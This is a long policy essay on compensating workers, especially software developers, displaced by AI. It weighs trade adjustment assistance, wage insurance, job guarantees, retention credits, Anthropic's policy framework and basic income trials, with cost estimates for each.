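The closest American precedent for compensating people displaced by AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which began in 1962 and helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. According to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), workers petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. If so, everyone dismissed from that workplace in the relevant period could get free retraining and up to three years of unemployment benefits while they trained.

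*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares similar workers whose petitions for retraining assistance happened to reach a lenient or a strict investigator. Workers with approved petitions gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total. The annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year, perhaps because the new skills lost their value. An earlier official evaluation was much less favourable, but it matched participants with displaced workers who only seemed similar. Hyman's method is better because the workers didn't choose their investigator.

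TAA's bigger failing was reaching so few people. Even after the financial crisis, it served only about 200,000 workers and cost less than $1 billion a year. Between 2009 and 2022, it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 people, or about $27,000 each. Spending the same amount per person on a tenth of America's software developers would cost about $4.6 billion, or 2 percent of what all developers earn in a year.

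Workers also had to show that trade had cost them their jobs, and investigators struggled to separate its effects from those of automation. In the early 2000s, the Department refused to help programmers whose work had moved abroad, arguing that software was not an "article" as the law required. It changed its policy in 2006, and Congress extended the programme to service workers in 2009. A scheme for workers displaced by AI would also have to establish why they lost their jobs, and employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs are unreliable. It would be simpler to help anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause.

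Jacob Leibenluft's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Equitable Growth, 2026) draws lessons for AI from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). As Economic Security Project summarises them, help must match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers choose what suits them. Congress let TAA lapse in 2022, and the Department of Labor stopped accepting new petitions, even though the programme was cheap and its best evaluation was favourable. That is a reason to doubt that society will compensate those who lose from automation.

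### Wage insurance

When a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, wage insurance pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. If it covers half the difference, a developer who used to earn $130,000 and takes an $80,000 job receives $105,000 a year while the payments last. This gives people a reason to search harder and to accept offers they would otherwise refuse.

From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over as an alternative to compulsory training. Hyman and colleagues studied 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms and compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could lead some people to stop working. To remove that effect, they subtracted the change at age 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed.

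Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who averaged $68,630. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for worse-paid jobs, and they calculate that the government recovered more in taxes and unused benefits than it paid out.

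The effect is surprisingly large, since the average recipient got only about $5,600 and many eligible workers got nothing. Trials abroad were less successful. Canada's had modest effects. It covered 75 percent of the drop in pay for two years, but only for people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. In Germany few people applied, perhaps because they had to do so before starting the new job. The American scheme covered less than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims. If millions had wage insurance, some would take vacancies that other jobseekers would have filled, and employers might offer lower pay.

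Wage insurance looks like better value than retraining for older workers. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings in Virginia.

### What would a developer receive?

A developer whose salary falls from $130,000 to $80,000 loses $50,000 a year. Wage insurance that covered half the loss would pay $25,000 a year, or $50,000 over two years. The TAA scheme, however, excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 and capped total payments at $10,000.

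| Rules | Payment over two years | Share of lost pay replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap, no limits | $50,000 | 50% |
| Half the gap, up to $10,000 in total | $10,000 | 10% |
| The TAA scheme | Nothing, because the new pay is too high | 0% |

A 55-year-old developer who went from a $130,000 job to a $50,000 one would have qualified for wage insurance. But half of the $80,000 difference is $40,000 a year, so the payments would have reached the $10,000 limit after three months.

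Even without the limits, wage insurance would leave most of a lasting loss uncovered. If the developer's pay stayed $50,000 lower for 20 years, payments of $50,000 would replace 5 percent of the $1 million lost. Wage insurance also doesn't cover the raises that people would have had in their old jobs, which made up most of the loss in the Pennsylvania example.

Higher limits would be hard to justify to taxpayers, many of whom earn far less than $80,000 and would object to paying $25,000 a year to someone who still earns that much. Developers could pay for the insurance themselves. If 5 percent of them claimed each year and each claimant received $50,000 in total, the premium would be $2,500 a year, or just under 2 percent of median pay.

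Such insurance would probably have to be compulsory. Hyman and colleagues suggest that insurers don't sell it because people who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy it. The economist Robert Litan has proposed a broader "transition insurance" and estimated its cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026). Nobody has tested whether payments large enough to matter to developers would pay for themselves, as the small TAA payments seem to have done.

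### The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl

Under a job guarantee, the government offers paid work to everyone in a certain group who wants it. Austria tried this from October 2020 to March 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied unemployment 90 years earlier. Residents who had been out of work for at least nine months could volunteer for about eight weeks of training and then a job that paid at least the minimum wage set by collective bargaining. Some participants got subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise. Its work included childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry, and participants designed some of the projects themselves (Kasy and Lehner, 2022).

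Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose which half would start the program four months earlier. Those who had started were better off financially and had more structure to their day, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose. Their physical health hardly changed. Jahoda had described structure, social contact and purpose as benefits of work, so the trial supports her view that money alone doesn't replace a job.

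Kasy and Lehner also compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared in Gramatneusiedl, and short-term unemployment didn't rise, so the new jobs don't seem to have displaced existing ones. Over three and a half years, eligible people spent 555 more days in work, partly because more of them found unsubsidised jobs. The employment service's costs rose by 28 percent at first, but after 18 months the scheme reduced them.

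The results are impressive, especially because most earlier public employment schemes did little to help people into ordinary jobs. But the town has a labour force of only about 4,000, and a capable local employment service designed the jobs around each person. Doing this for a million people would be much harder. Unlike most developers, the participants had also been unemployed for a long time and had few alternatives.

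### Would a guarantee suit programmers?

In September 2026, Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution calling for an enforceable legal right to a job for every American adult who wants one. The Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) describes jobs in child and elder care, public transport and environmental protection that the federal government would fund and local communities would organise. They would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). The resolution itself would not create or fund the programme.

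A full-time job at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year, slightly more than the median American job. Every million participants would cost $52 billion in wages, plus benefits, supervision and materials. Many people who already have jobs would gain by switching, so the government might have to employ far more people than are now unemployed. Pressley expects employers to raise pay to keep their staff and counts this as an advantage. Critics expect some employers to raise prices or close.

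Finding suitable work for participants is also a problem. Good childcare, for example, needs trained staff who stay for years, but a job guarantee has to hire whoever applies, often during a recession, and let them leave when they find something better. A town could hire permanent staff to do valuable work, and participants may soon notice if the work they are given isn't valuable. The Gramatneusiedl programme seems to have avoided this by fitting jobs to people, but on a small scale.

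A guaranteed job paying $52,000 would mean a large pay cut for most developers and make little use of their skills. A government could instead hire former developers to improve public software, but if AI had made their labour unnecessary, the government could get the same work done for less money. The guarantee would do more for developers who had run out of savings. Guaranteed jobs would also include health care, which matters because many Americans lose their health insurance along with their job. The economist Edwards (2026) suggests letting people choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits, and considers health insurance the main obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed.

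Representative Greg Casar has introduced a more limited bill. It would tax AI use and spend the money on jobs in construction and care if AI caused mass unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

### Paying firms to keep their staff

Governments can also try to prevent layoffs by giving a tax credit to firms that adopt AI but move their workers into new roles. But firms would also collect the credit for people they were going to keep anyway. Suppose a firm has 100 developers and would dismiss ten of them without the credit. A credit of $10,000 for each developer it keeps would cost up to $1 million to save ten jobs, or up to $100,000 per job.

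Subsidies of this kind work best when the downturn is temporary. In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*, Giupponi and Landais (2023) studied an Italian scheme that paid part of workers' wages when firms cut their hours. The scheme saved jobs in the short run, but in a long slump it tended to keep workers in weak firms when stronger ones could have employed them. If AI permanently takes over a developer's work, a credit can only delay the loss. The delay can still help, since workers tend to lose less when their occupation shrinks slowly.

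The American tax system currently favors spending on AI over spending on training. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, whose proposals appear in a summary published by Anthropic, points out that firms can deduct the whole cost of an AI system at once but face many restrictions when they deduct training costs. She would let them deduct all job-related training immediately and remove the $5,250 annual limit on tax-free education assistance. This would make retraining cheaper relative to layoffs without paying firms for every worker they keep.

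### Anthropic's plan

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Economic Policy Framework*, which combines many of these measures and ties them to the American unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, training tied to employers, tax credits for keeping staff, easier entry to licensed occupations, investment accounts that can hold shares in AI companies |
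| About 10% | Unemployment benefits that lengthen automatically, help for the worst-hit industries, payments for people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job, rules to slow displacement |
| Above any past peak | Long-term income support, more public spending on work such as care, and possibly new taxes and a basic income |

Anthropic sells the technology that would cause the displacement, and Fortune (2026) reported that it published the plan while moving towards a public share sale. The software developer Schmalbach argues on his blog that the plan sounds responsible but also protects the company's business interests. His argument has some merit, because taxpayers would fund most of the measures at 5 percent unemployment, and Anthropic would support rules to slow displacement only at around 10 percent.

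On the other hand, Anthropic lists taxes on AI use as an option for the worst case, and it cites evidence against some of its own proposals, including the weak results of wage insurance in Canada and Germany. It also promised $350 million for research and a fellowship programme, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. That is a large corporate gift, but less than TAA spent in 2021 on about 21,000 people.

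Gizmodo wrote in a headline that Anthropic had only "a concept of a plan" for unemployment of 25 percent, the level reached in 1933. The criticism is fair for that scenario, since Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend specific policies. Its proposals for less severe unemployment are much more specific.

For programmers, the more serious flaw is that the plan relies on the national unemployment rate, which was 4.3 percent at the time. The American labour force is about 170 million people. If all 1.7 million software developers lost their jobs and nobody else did, unemployment would rise by one percentage point, to 5.3 percent. That wouldn't trigger the measures for 10 percent unemployment, which would require almost 10 million more unemployed people than when the plan came out. Anthropic also recommends watching other signals, such as wages and the number of people who have stopped looking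 for work, but it doesn't say what levels should trigger help.

Senator Ron Wyden's bill has a similar weakness. It would let people claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, compared with the current standard of up to 26, but only once unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A trigger based on conditions in each occupation would help programmers sooner, though officials would have to decide which jobs belong to the same occupation.

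### Help for people who were never hired

A graduate who can't find a first programming job gets nothing from wage insurance, because there is no old wage to compare with the new one. These graduates usually can't claim unemployment benefits either, and TAA required a layoff. Retention credits could make things worse for beginners, since a firm that is paid to keep its existing developers has fewer openings.

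Anthropic's proposed payments to people who can't find a first job would help, but they are among its measures for 10 percent unemployment. Its $150 million fellowship programme is for people early in their careers, but that would pay only 3,000 people $50,000 each for one year. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would fund training and paid work that leads to a qualification, according to endorsements published by his office (*Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). This suits beginners better because it doesn't require them to have lost a job.

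The best evidence for such an approach comes from Year Up, an American programme for 18- to 24-year-olds without degrees. Participants take six months of classes in fields such as information technology and finance, then work as interns for six months. In a randomised trial, they earned about $7,000 to $8,000 a year more than the control group from the third year on. The programme cost about $28,000 per person, of which employers paid more than half. A place for each of the roughly 25,000 young developers whose jobs have disappeared would cost about $700 million. But computer science graduates already have more training than Year Up provides, and the programme worked because employers wanted its interns.

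If employers don't want beginners, the government can make them cheaper to hire. The economic case for doing this in software is that firms may train too few juniors on their own. Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden cut the payroll tax on workers aged 26 and under from 31 to 15 percent of pay. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) found in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* that the cut raised young people's employment by 2 to 3 percentage points.

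American employers pay a payroll tax of only 7.65 percent for most workers, so abolishing it for young people would have about half the effect on labour costs. A firm would save about $6,900 a year on a junior developer earning $90,000. That might persuade a firm undecided about hiring a beginner, but probably not one that expects a coding agent to do the same work for $10,000.

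## What do trials of basic income show?

People who receive a modest regular payment with no conditions mostly keep working. In the most thorough recent American trial, recipients worked slightly less, did not find better jobs and were happier only in the first year. Schemes in Finland, Germany, Kenya and Alaska produced little or no drop in work. But all these payments were far too small to replace a software developer's salary, and nobody has tried a basic income in an economy where machines do most of the work.

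A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. Most trials have instead tested a guaranteed income, which goes to a chosen group, usually poor people. Ireland's payments to artists were a guaranteed income.

### The OpenResearch trial

From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped fund, ran the study with economists from four universities. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and had household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. Their household income averaged $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment was worth 40 percent of that.

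All participants got $50 a month at first, and the researchers then chose at random who would get $1,000. The $50 gave the control group a reason to keep answering surveys, and 96 percent of participants were still responding near the end. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) combines data from these surveys, employers' reports to state agencies, and diaries that participants kept on their phones.

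| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the extra $950 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63% | 4.1 points lower |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | 1.3 fewer |
| Hours worked per week, with partner | 40.7 | 2.5 fewer |
| Own yearly income, without the payments | $33,500 | about $1,800 lower |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | $48,200 | about $3,200 lower |
| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | 0.8 months longer |

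For every extra dollar they received, households earned about 28 cents less, so they were about 72 cents better off. Employment fell by 2.3 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 in employers' reports, which miss some freelance and gig work. The 4.1 figure combines the two. The income figures are also uncertain. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that wages fell by about $1,600 a year, with a margin of error of roughly $1,800 either way.

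Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The trial found no sign, on 35 measures of job quality, that the money helped people hold out for a better job, which is one hope for guaranteed income. Recipients' hourly pay was 13 cents lower on average, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. They were more likely than the control group to look for work, but sent fewer applications. They were also more interested in starting a business, but not significantly more likely to start one. They did not earn significantly more qualifications, although people in their twenties may have studied a little more.

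Life satisfaction and mood improved in the first year, then returned to the control group's level, so a one-year trial would have shown only the improvement. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, found the same pattern for mental health and no improvement in physical health.

The trial is only weak evidence of how programmers would respond. The payments did not reduce wages among the roughly one-fifth of participants with a bachelor's degree, but people from better-off households cut their work more than the poorest did. Both results come from exploratory comparisons of small groups, so either could be due to chance.

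### Why the same results produced opposite headlines

Landry (2024), of the Jain Family Institute, points out that two conflicting headlines were about the same research. When the first results came out, one headline said that cash left poor people worse off, and the other said that the results had proved guaranteed income's "critical role in supporting families".

According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients had $48,278 a year by the third year, including the payments, compared with $38,767 in the control group, so the first headline is wrong about income. Both groups earned much more than at the start because the economy was recovering from the pandemic, but the control group's earnings rose faster.

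Vivalt and colleagues conclude that the payments moderately reduced how much people worked, and that more study, care for relatives or better jobs did not make up for it. They add that people clearly valued the time off, since they gave up pay to get it. Because people on low incomes pay little tax, the fall in work would have cost the government only about 4 cents in revenue for each dollar paid out.

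OpenResearch's own summary describes the results more favourably, as greater "agency", meaning more freedom to choose. One of its examples is Lisa, who took a low-paid job with good prospects because the payments covered her bills, and was earning close to six figures two years later. Another is Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, and who stopped for a while and played video games. Both probably made sensible use of the money. But average pay didn't rise, as it would have if many recipients had done as well as Lisa.

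Many supporters would want a basic income even if it never improved anyone's career. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the campaign group Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) asks how everyone else will share the wealth if a few companies produce more with fewer workers. She also cites the futurist Martin Ford's argument that businesses will lose their customers if wages stop reaching most households. A trial with 1,000 recipients can't answer her question or test Ford's argument.

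Opponents such as Bandoch and Corinth (2026) argue in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* that a national scheme would weaken the incentive to work and push up prices. Hours worked fell by about 5 percent in the trial, which partly supports the claim about work but is far from a mass withdrawal from the job market. The trial provides no evidence about the effect on prices.

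### Finland, Germany, Kenya and Alaska

| Scheme | Payment | Recipients | Comparison | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for two years | 2,000 unemployed people, chosen at random | Other people on the same benefits | None clear in the first year, about six more days of work in the second |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for three years | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | 1,580 similar people, assigned at random | None found, with both groups at about 40 hours a week |
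| Kenya, from 2018 | About $22.50 a month for 2 or 12 years, or about $500 at once | Adults in 195 villages, chosen at random | 100 other villages | No overall fall, but a shift from wage work to self-employment |
| Alaska, since 1982 | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Nearly all residents, including children | A weighted average of other states | No fall in employment, but more part-time work |

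Finland's trial mainly tested whether unemployed people would be more likely to work if they could keep their full payment after finding a job. The €560 roughly matched the basic unemployment benefit, so people who stayed unemployed had about as much money as before. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found that this large increase in the reward for working had no significant effect on employment in the first year. The small gain in the second year is hard to interpret, because the government had meanwhile tightened the benefit rules for other jobseekers.

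Finnish recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. But only about 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group answered the survey. If satisfied recipients were more willing to reply, the true difference was smaller.

Donors paid for the German trial through an association that campaigns for basic income, and the German Institute for Economic Research led the evaluation. Recipients saved much of the money and were more satisfied with their lives. They had no children at home to spend more time with, and most had steady jobs they would still need after the payments ended. In the American trial, by contrast, single parents cut their work by 2.8 hours a week.

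The German trial was also too small to rule out the American result. If people's weekly hours typically differ from the average by about 10, the margin of error with 122 recipients is nearly two hours either way, so a fall of 1.3 hours could easily go unnoticed. Adjusting for the hours each person worked before the trial would narrow the margin somewhat.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays people who are far poorer and often can't borrow. A small payment there can buy stock for a market stall, which lets people work for themselves instead of on someone else's farm. *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports that after about two years, people who got a lump sum or expected 12 years of payments had expanded their businesses more than people who expected only two years of payments. An American developer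 who wants to start a company usually has other ways to raise a few hundred dollars, so developers are unlikely to benefit in the same way.

Alaska's scheme is the only one of these that is both universal and permanent. It pays residents a dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. Employment did not fall, but the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that people spent the dividend at local businesses, which then hired more staff, offsetting any fall in the supply of labour.

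A simpler explanation is that the dividend is small. It came to about $134 a month per person in 2019, a seventh of the extra money in the OpenResearch trial. If the effect were proportional to the payment, employment would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, which would be very hard to detect in one state's figures. A family of four got four dividends, so the effect on parents could be larger. Still, the Alaskan and OpenResearch results are compatible.

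In other American trials, larger payments didn't consistently reduce work more. Baby's First Years gave poor mothers $333 a month and found no effect on their employment. In Compton, California, where payments averaged about $450 a month, Jain Family Institute's *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* reports that households earned less from other sources and also spent less, apparently because they were paying off debts. The fairest estimate is probably that $1,000 a month would make low-income Americans work about 5 percent less, and that much smaller payments would have effects too small to measure reliably.

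### The San Francisco Bay Area and workers displaced by AI

More than 250 guaranteed income pilots have run in the United States over the past decade, according to Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). Many of them can't show what the money achieved because they were small or had no comparison group, according to the University of Chicago Inclusive Economy Lab (2025). In the OpenResearch trial, the share of recipients with jobs rose from 58 to 72 percent, while the share in the control group rose from 59 to 74 percent. Without a control group, the rise among recipients could have been mistaken for an effect of the payments.

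Technology companies and their founders have taken a particular interest in pilots near their offices. Between 2019 and 2025, more than $65 million in public money and donations went to pilots in the Bay Area, and at least 10,000 people received cash, according to a press article on the Economic Security Project's site. All of these pilots chose recipients by income, housing or other circumstances, so none was universal.

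In Oakland, 300 poor families received $500 a month for 18 months from 2021. Public News Service (2025) reports that their housing became more stable and more of them found work. The sample was mostly women with children, and the trial again coincided with the recovery from the pandemic.

Newer pilots are better designed but have produced few results so far. *Google Gets Behind Guaranteed Income to Relieve Homelessness on Its Home Turf* describes a San Francisco pilot, supported by Google, that set out to pay $1,000 a month for a year to 225 families at risk of homelessness and $50 to 225 others. MedPath's *Silicon Valley Guaranteed Income Project* describes another that compares $1,000 a month with $6,500 at the start followed by $500 a month. Both versions total $12,000 over a year, so the comparison could show whether families do better with a large sum up front, as Kenyan businesses did.

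Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, has four pilots that pay $1,200 a month for two years to groups such as young people leaving foster care and people leaving prison. About 335 people get the money and 470 don't. A county supervisor who champions the scheme told San José Spotlight that she didn't expect it to continue, because the county had no lasting source of money for it.

The New York Times followed some recipients of about $1,300 a month for a year. One of its reporters said in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) that recipients could take their children to an amusement park for the first time or order what they liked in a restaurant. One mother used the money to help support her own mother and sister, who had moved in with her. Employment figures don't measure these benefits, but a few stories can't show how common they were.

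In March 2026, two nonprofits began the AI Dividend, which pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities because of AI. The initial $300,000 is enough for 25 people, and the organisers hope AI companies will contribute more. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) objects that the scheme is not a basic income, which it defines as paid to everyone.

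Moneywise reports that one of the organisers, the software engineer Kaitlin Cort, told the journalist Brian Merchant that students she mentors were struggling to find engineering jobs. The programme focuses on technology workers, but also on call centre workers, copywriters and journalists. It is too small to show how cash affects employment. Even with 50 recipients, a fall in employment like the one in the OpenResearch trial would mean two fewer people in work.

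### Permanent payments, prices and taxes

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, raises a reasonable objection to temporary trials in OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). A person who will receive $1,000 a month for only three years has good reason to keep a job, but some people might retire early or choose a less demanding career if the payment were permanent.

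The OpenResearch data suggest that the effects of temporary and permanent payments may differ less than economic theory predicts. In the standard theory, people spread a temporary windfall over their whole lives, so recipients should have saved about 90 percent of the money and spent about $95 a month more than the control group, but they saved almost nothing. If they treated the payments as ordinary monthly income, their response could be a fair guide to how people would behave in the first years of a permanent scheme. The trial can't show whether teenagers would choose different careers if they expected $1,000 a month for life.

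A trial of this size also cannot affect prices or wages. When a few hundred people around Dallas work less, employers can replace them at the same pay. If everyone received the money, employers might have to raise wages to attract staff, and landlords could raise rents where housing is scarce. The best evidence on prices comes from another GiveDirectly scheme in Kenya, which gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 households. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found that prices hardly rose, although the money amounted to over 15 percent of the local economy. But the money came from donors abroad, and local shops and workers had time to spare. An American scheme would redistribute money within the country, and it is much harder to add housing in San Francisco than to expand trade in a Kenyan village.

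Trial participants also don't pay extra tax to fund their payments. Suppose a government funds $12,000 a year for everyone with an extra 20 percent tax on earnings. Someone who earns $60,000 pays $12,000 more in tax and gets $12,000 back, so their income doesn't change. But they now keep 20 cents less of every extra dollar they earn, so they may turn down overtime. The OpenResearch trial measured the effect of having more money, but not the effect of the higher tax. A developer who earns $135,980 would pay about $27,200 more in tax and end up about $15,200 poorer. They might work more to protect their standard of living, or less because they keep less of what they earn.

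Strain would rather top up the pay of people who work. If someone lost a $40,000 job and could find only a $25,000 one, the government might pay the $15,000 difference. Paycheck Plus, a much smaller credit for low-paid workers without children, was tested in two cities. It raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points in New York in the second and third years, but had no significant effect in Atlanta. Such a credit encourages people to take a job but gives nothing to those whom no employer will hire.

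### When is working less a loss?

OpenResearch made its payments mostly while American employers were short of staff. If a warehouse worker cut her hours in 2022, some parcels probably went out late or the firm had to pay more to replace her. That was a loss to society, but she gained time that she valued more than the pay she gave up.

Suppose instead that an economy has 100 people who want to work but only 80 jobs. If four workers quit because they have a basic income, four of the 20 unemployed people can take their jobs. Output stays the same, and unemployment falls from 20 people to 16. In this case, the fall in labour supply redistributes scarce jobs, and the loss that Vivalt and colleagues measured largely disappears.

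From 1988, Austria let older unemployed people in some regions claim benefits for up to four years. *Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs* (Lalive, Landais and Zweimüller, 2015) found that these people stayed out of work longer, but that other jobseekers in the same regions got jobs faster because they had less competition.

The argument holds only when jobs are scarce, as in a deep recession. Over longer periods the number of jobs isn't fixed, and employers may create more if people are available, as they did for young women after telephone companies switched to dial. If AI instead lowers pay until everyone who wants a job can have one, working less still reduces output, but only by about what the work was worth. If an hour of human work is worth $5, society loses only about $5 of output when someone spends that hour with their children instead.

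People who stop working for several years may still struggle to return, though it is mildly reassuring that employment among OpenResearch recipients moved closer to the control group's as the payments ended. These recipients also chose to work less, whereas money would probably relieve only some of the unhappiness of people no firm will hire.

One compromise is to pay people only when jobs are scarce. In OPB's report, Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, suggests payments that start automatically when rising unemployment signals a recession. People would then get the money when working less does the least harm. But a trigger based on national unemployment, like Anthropic's plan, could miss a slump confined to programming.

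### What would $12,000 a year do for a developer?

A payment of $12,000 is about 9 percent of the median American developer's salary of $135,980. The table compares the payment with what developers might lose each year in different situations.

| What happens to the developer | Yearly loss | Share that $12,000 replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls by 5 percent, as in Sweden's declining occupations | $6,800 | All of it |
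| Takes an $80,000 job | $55,980 | 21% |
| Takes a job at the national median of $50,980 | $85,000 | 14% |
| Finds no work | $135,980 | 9% |

To replace half of a developer's salary, a basic income would have to be almost $5,700 a month, nearly six times the OpenResearch payment. People might respond very differently to that much money, and none of these trials has tested payments that large.

A single person with no income beyond the $12,000 would be below the official poverty line, which is about $16,000. The money wouldn't pay the mortgage on a house bought on a developer's salary. Health insurance alone could use up most of it, since the average employer's plan for one person costs more than $9,000 a year and people who lose their jobs often have to pay the full price themselves.

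The payment could still give developers who lose their jobs more time. A developer with $60,000 in savings who spends $4,000 a month will run out of money after 15 months, or after 20 with an extra $1,000 a month. That could be long enough to retrain or wait for the job market to improve. OpenResearch's recipients did search for slightly longer without finding better jobs, but they were mostly looking for low-paid work, where jobs may not differ much. Developers' options vary more, so they could gain more from waiting.

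Unlike wage insurance and unemployment benefits, a basic income would reach computer science graduates who have never had a programming job. If one took a $35,000 job in a shop, the payment would raise their income by about a third. They would keep the payment if they later found a job in software, so it would give them no reason to turn one down.

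## Who would pay for redistribution, and would it last?

The United States could afford to replace the pay that displaced programmers lose. It could also afford a modest basic income for every adult, but only with much higher taxes, since AI companies don't yet earn nearly enough to fund one. It is less clear that voters would approve such payments and keep them. Workers in other countries who lose their jobs have even less reason to expect payments.

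### What $12,000 a year for every adult would cost

Paying every adult in the United States $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, about 60 percent of the federal government's yearly revenue. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) puts the adult population at 269.8 million in July 2025. The government already spends far more than it collects. It took in $4.8 trillion and spent $6.8 trillion in the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

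The $3.24 trillion is the gross cost. Many people would return some or all of their payment in extra tax, so the amount that moves from richer to poorer people is much smaller. Suppose a country has five adults and funds the payment with a 20 percent tax on their other income.

| Other income | Payment | Extra tax | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
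| $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 | −$4,000 |
| $160,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 | −$20,000 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but the two richest people lose only $24,000 between them, which is the net cost.

Supporters of basic income prefer the net figure. Widerquist's *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017) estimated that $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child would have a gross cost of $3.415 trillion a year but a net cost of $539 billion. The World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) gives about $900 billion for $12,000 per adult citizen and $4,000 per child.

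These net costs are low partly because the assumed tax rates are high. Widerquist's calculation assumes that a household returns 50 cents of every dollar of other income until it has returned its whole payment, and the World Economic Forum's assumes 40 cents. At 50 percent, a single adult has returned the full $12,000 once they earn $24,000, compared with $60,000 at 20 percent, which means far fewer people gain. But a shop worker who pays 50 percent on top of existing taxes keeps less than half of any extra pay. The net cost is the better measure of what richer people give up, but it doesn't show how much the scheme could discourage poorer people from working.

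A flat tax of about 14 percent on all personal income would cover the gross cost, if nobody worked less or hid income to avoid it. This rate is based on 2024 GDP of $29.3 trillion and an estimate in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) that personal income is roughly 80 percent of GDP. A developer earning $135,980 would pay about $18,800 in extra tax and get $12,000 back. Total American taxes would rise from around 25 percent of GDP to 36 percent, close to Germany's level. A country can therefore function with taxes that high, although German taxes also pay for health insurance.

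### The cost of paying only programmers

It would be far cheaper to compensate programmers alone.

| What the government pays for | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| $12,000 for every adult, gross | $3,240 billion |
| The full pay of all 1.7 million software developers | $234 billion |
| The gap between their pay and the national median | $146 billion |
| The full pay of a tenth of developers | $23 billion |
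| $90,000 for each of 25,000 missing jobs for young developers | $2.3 billion |

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A 10 percent tax on this revenue would raise $6.8 billion a year, which would cover almost a third of what a tenth of developers earn, or give every adult $25. For a 10 percent tax to fund the basic income, AI companies would need annual revenue of $32 trillion, more than America's GDP in 2024.

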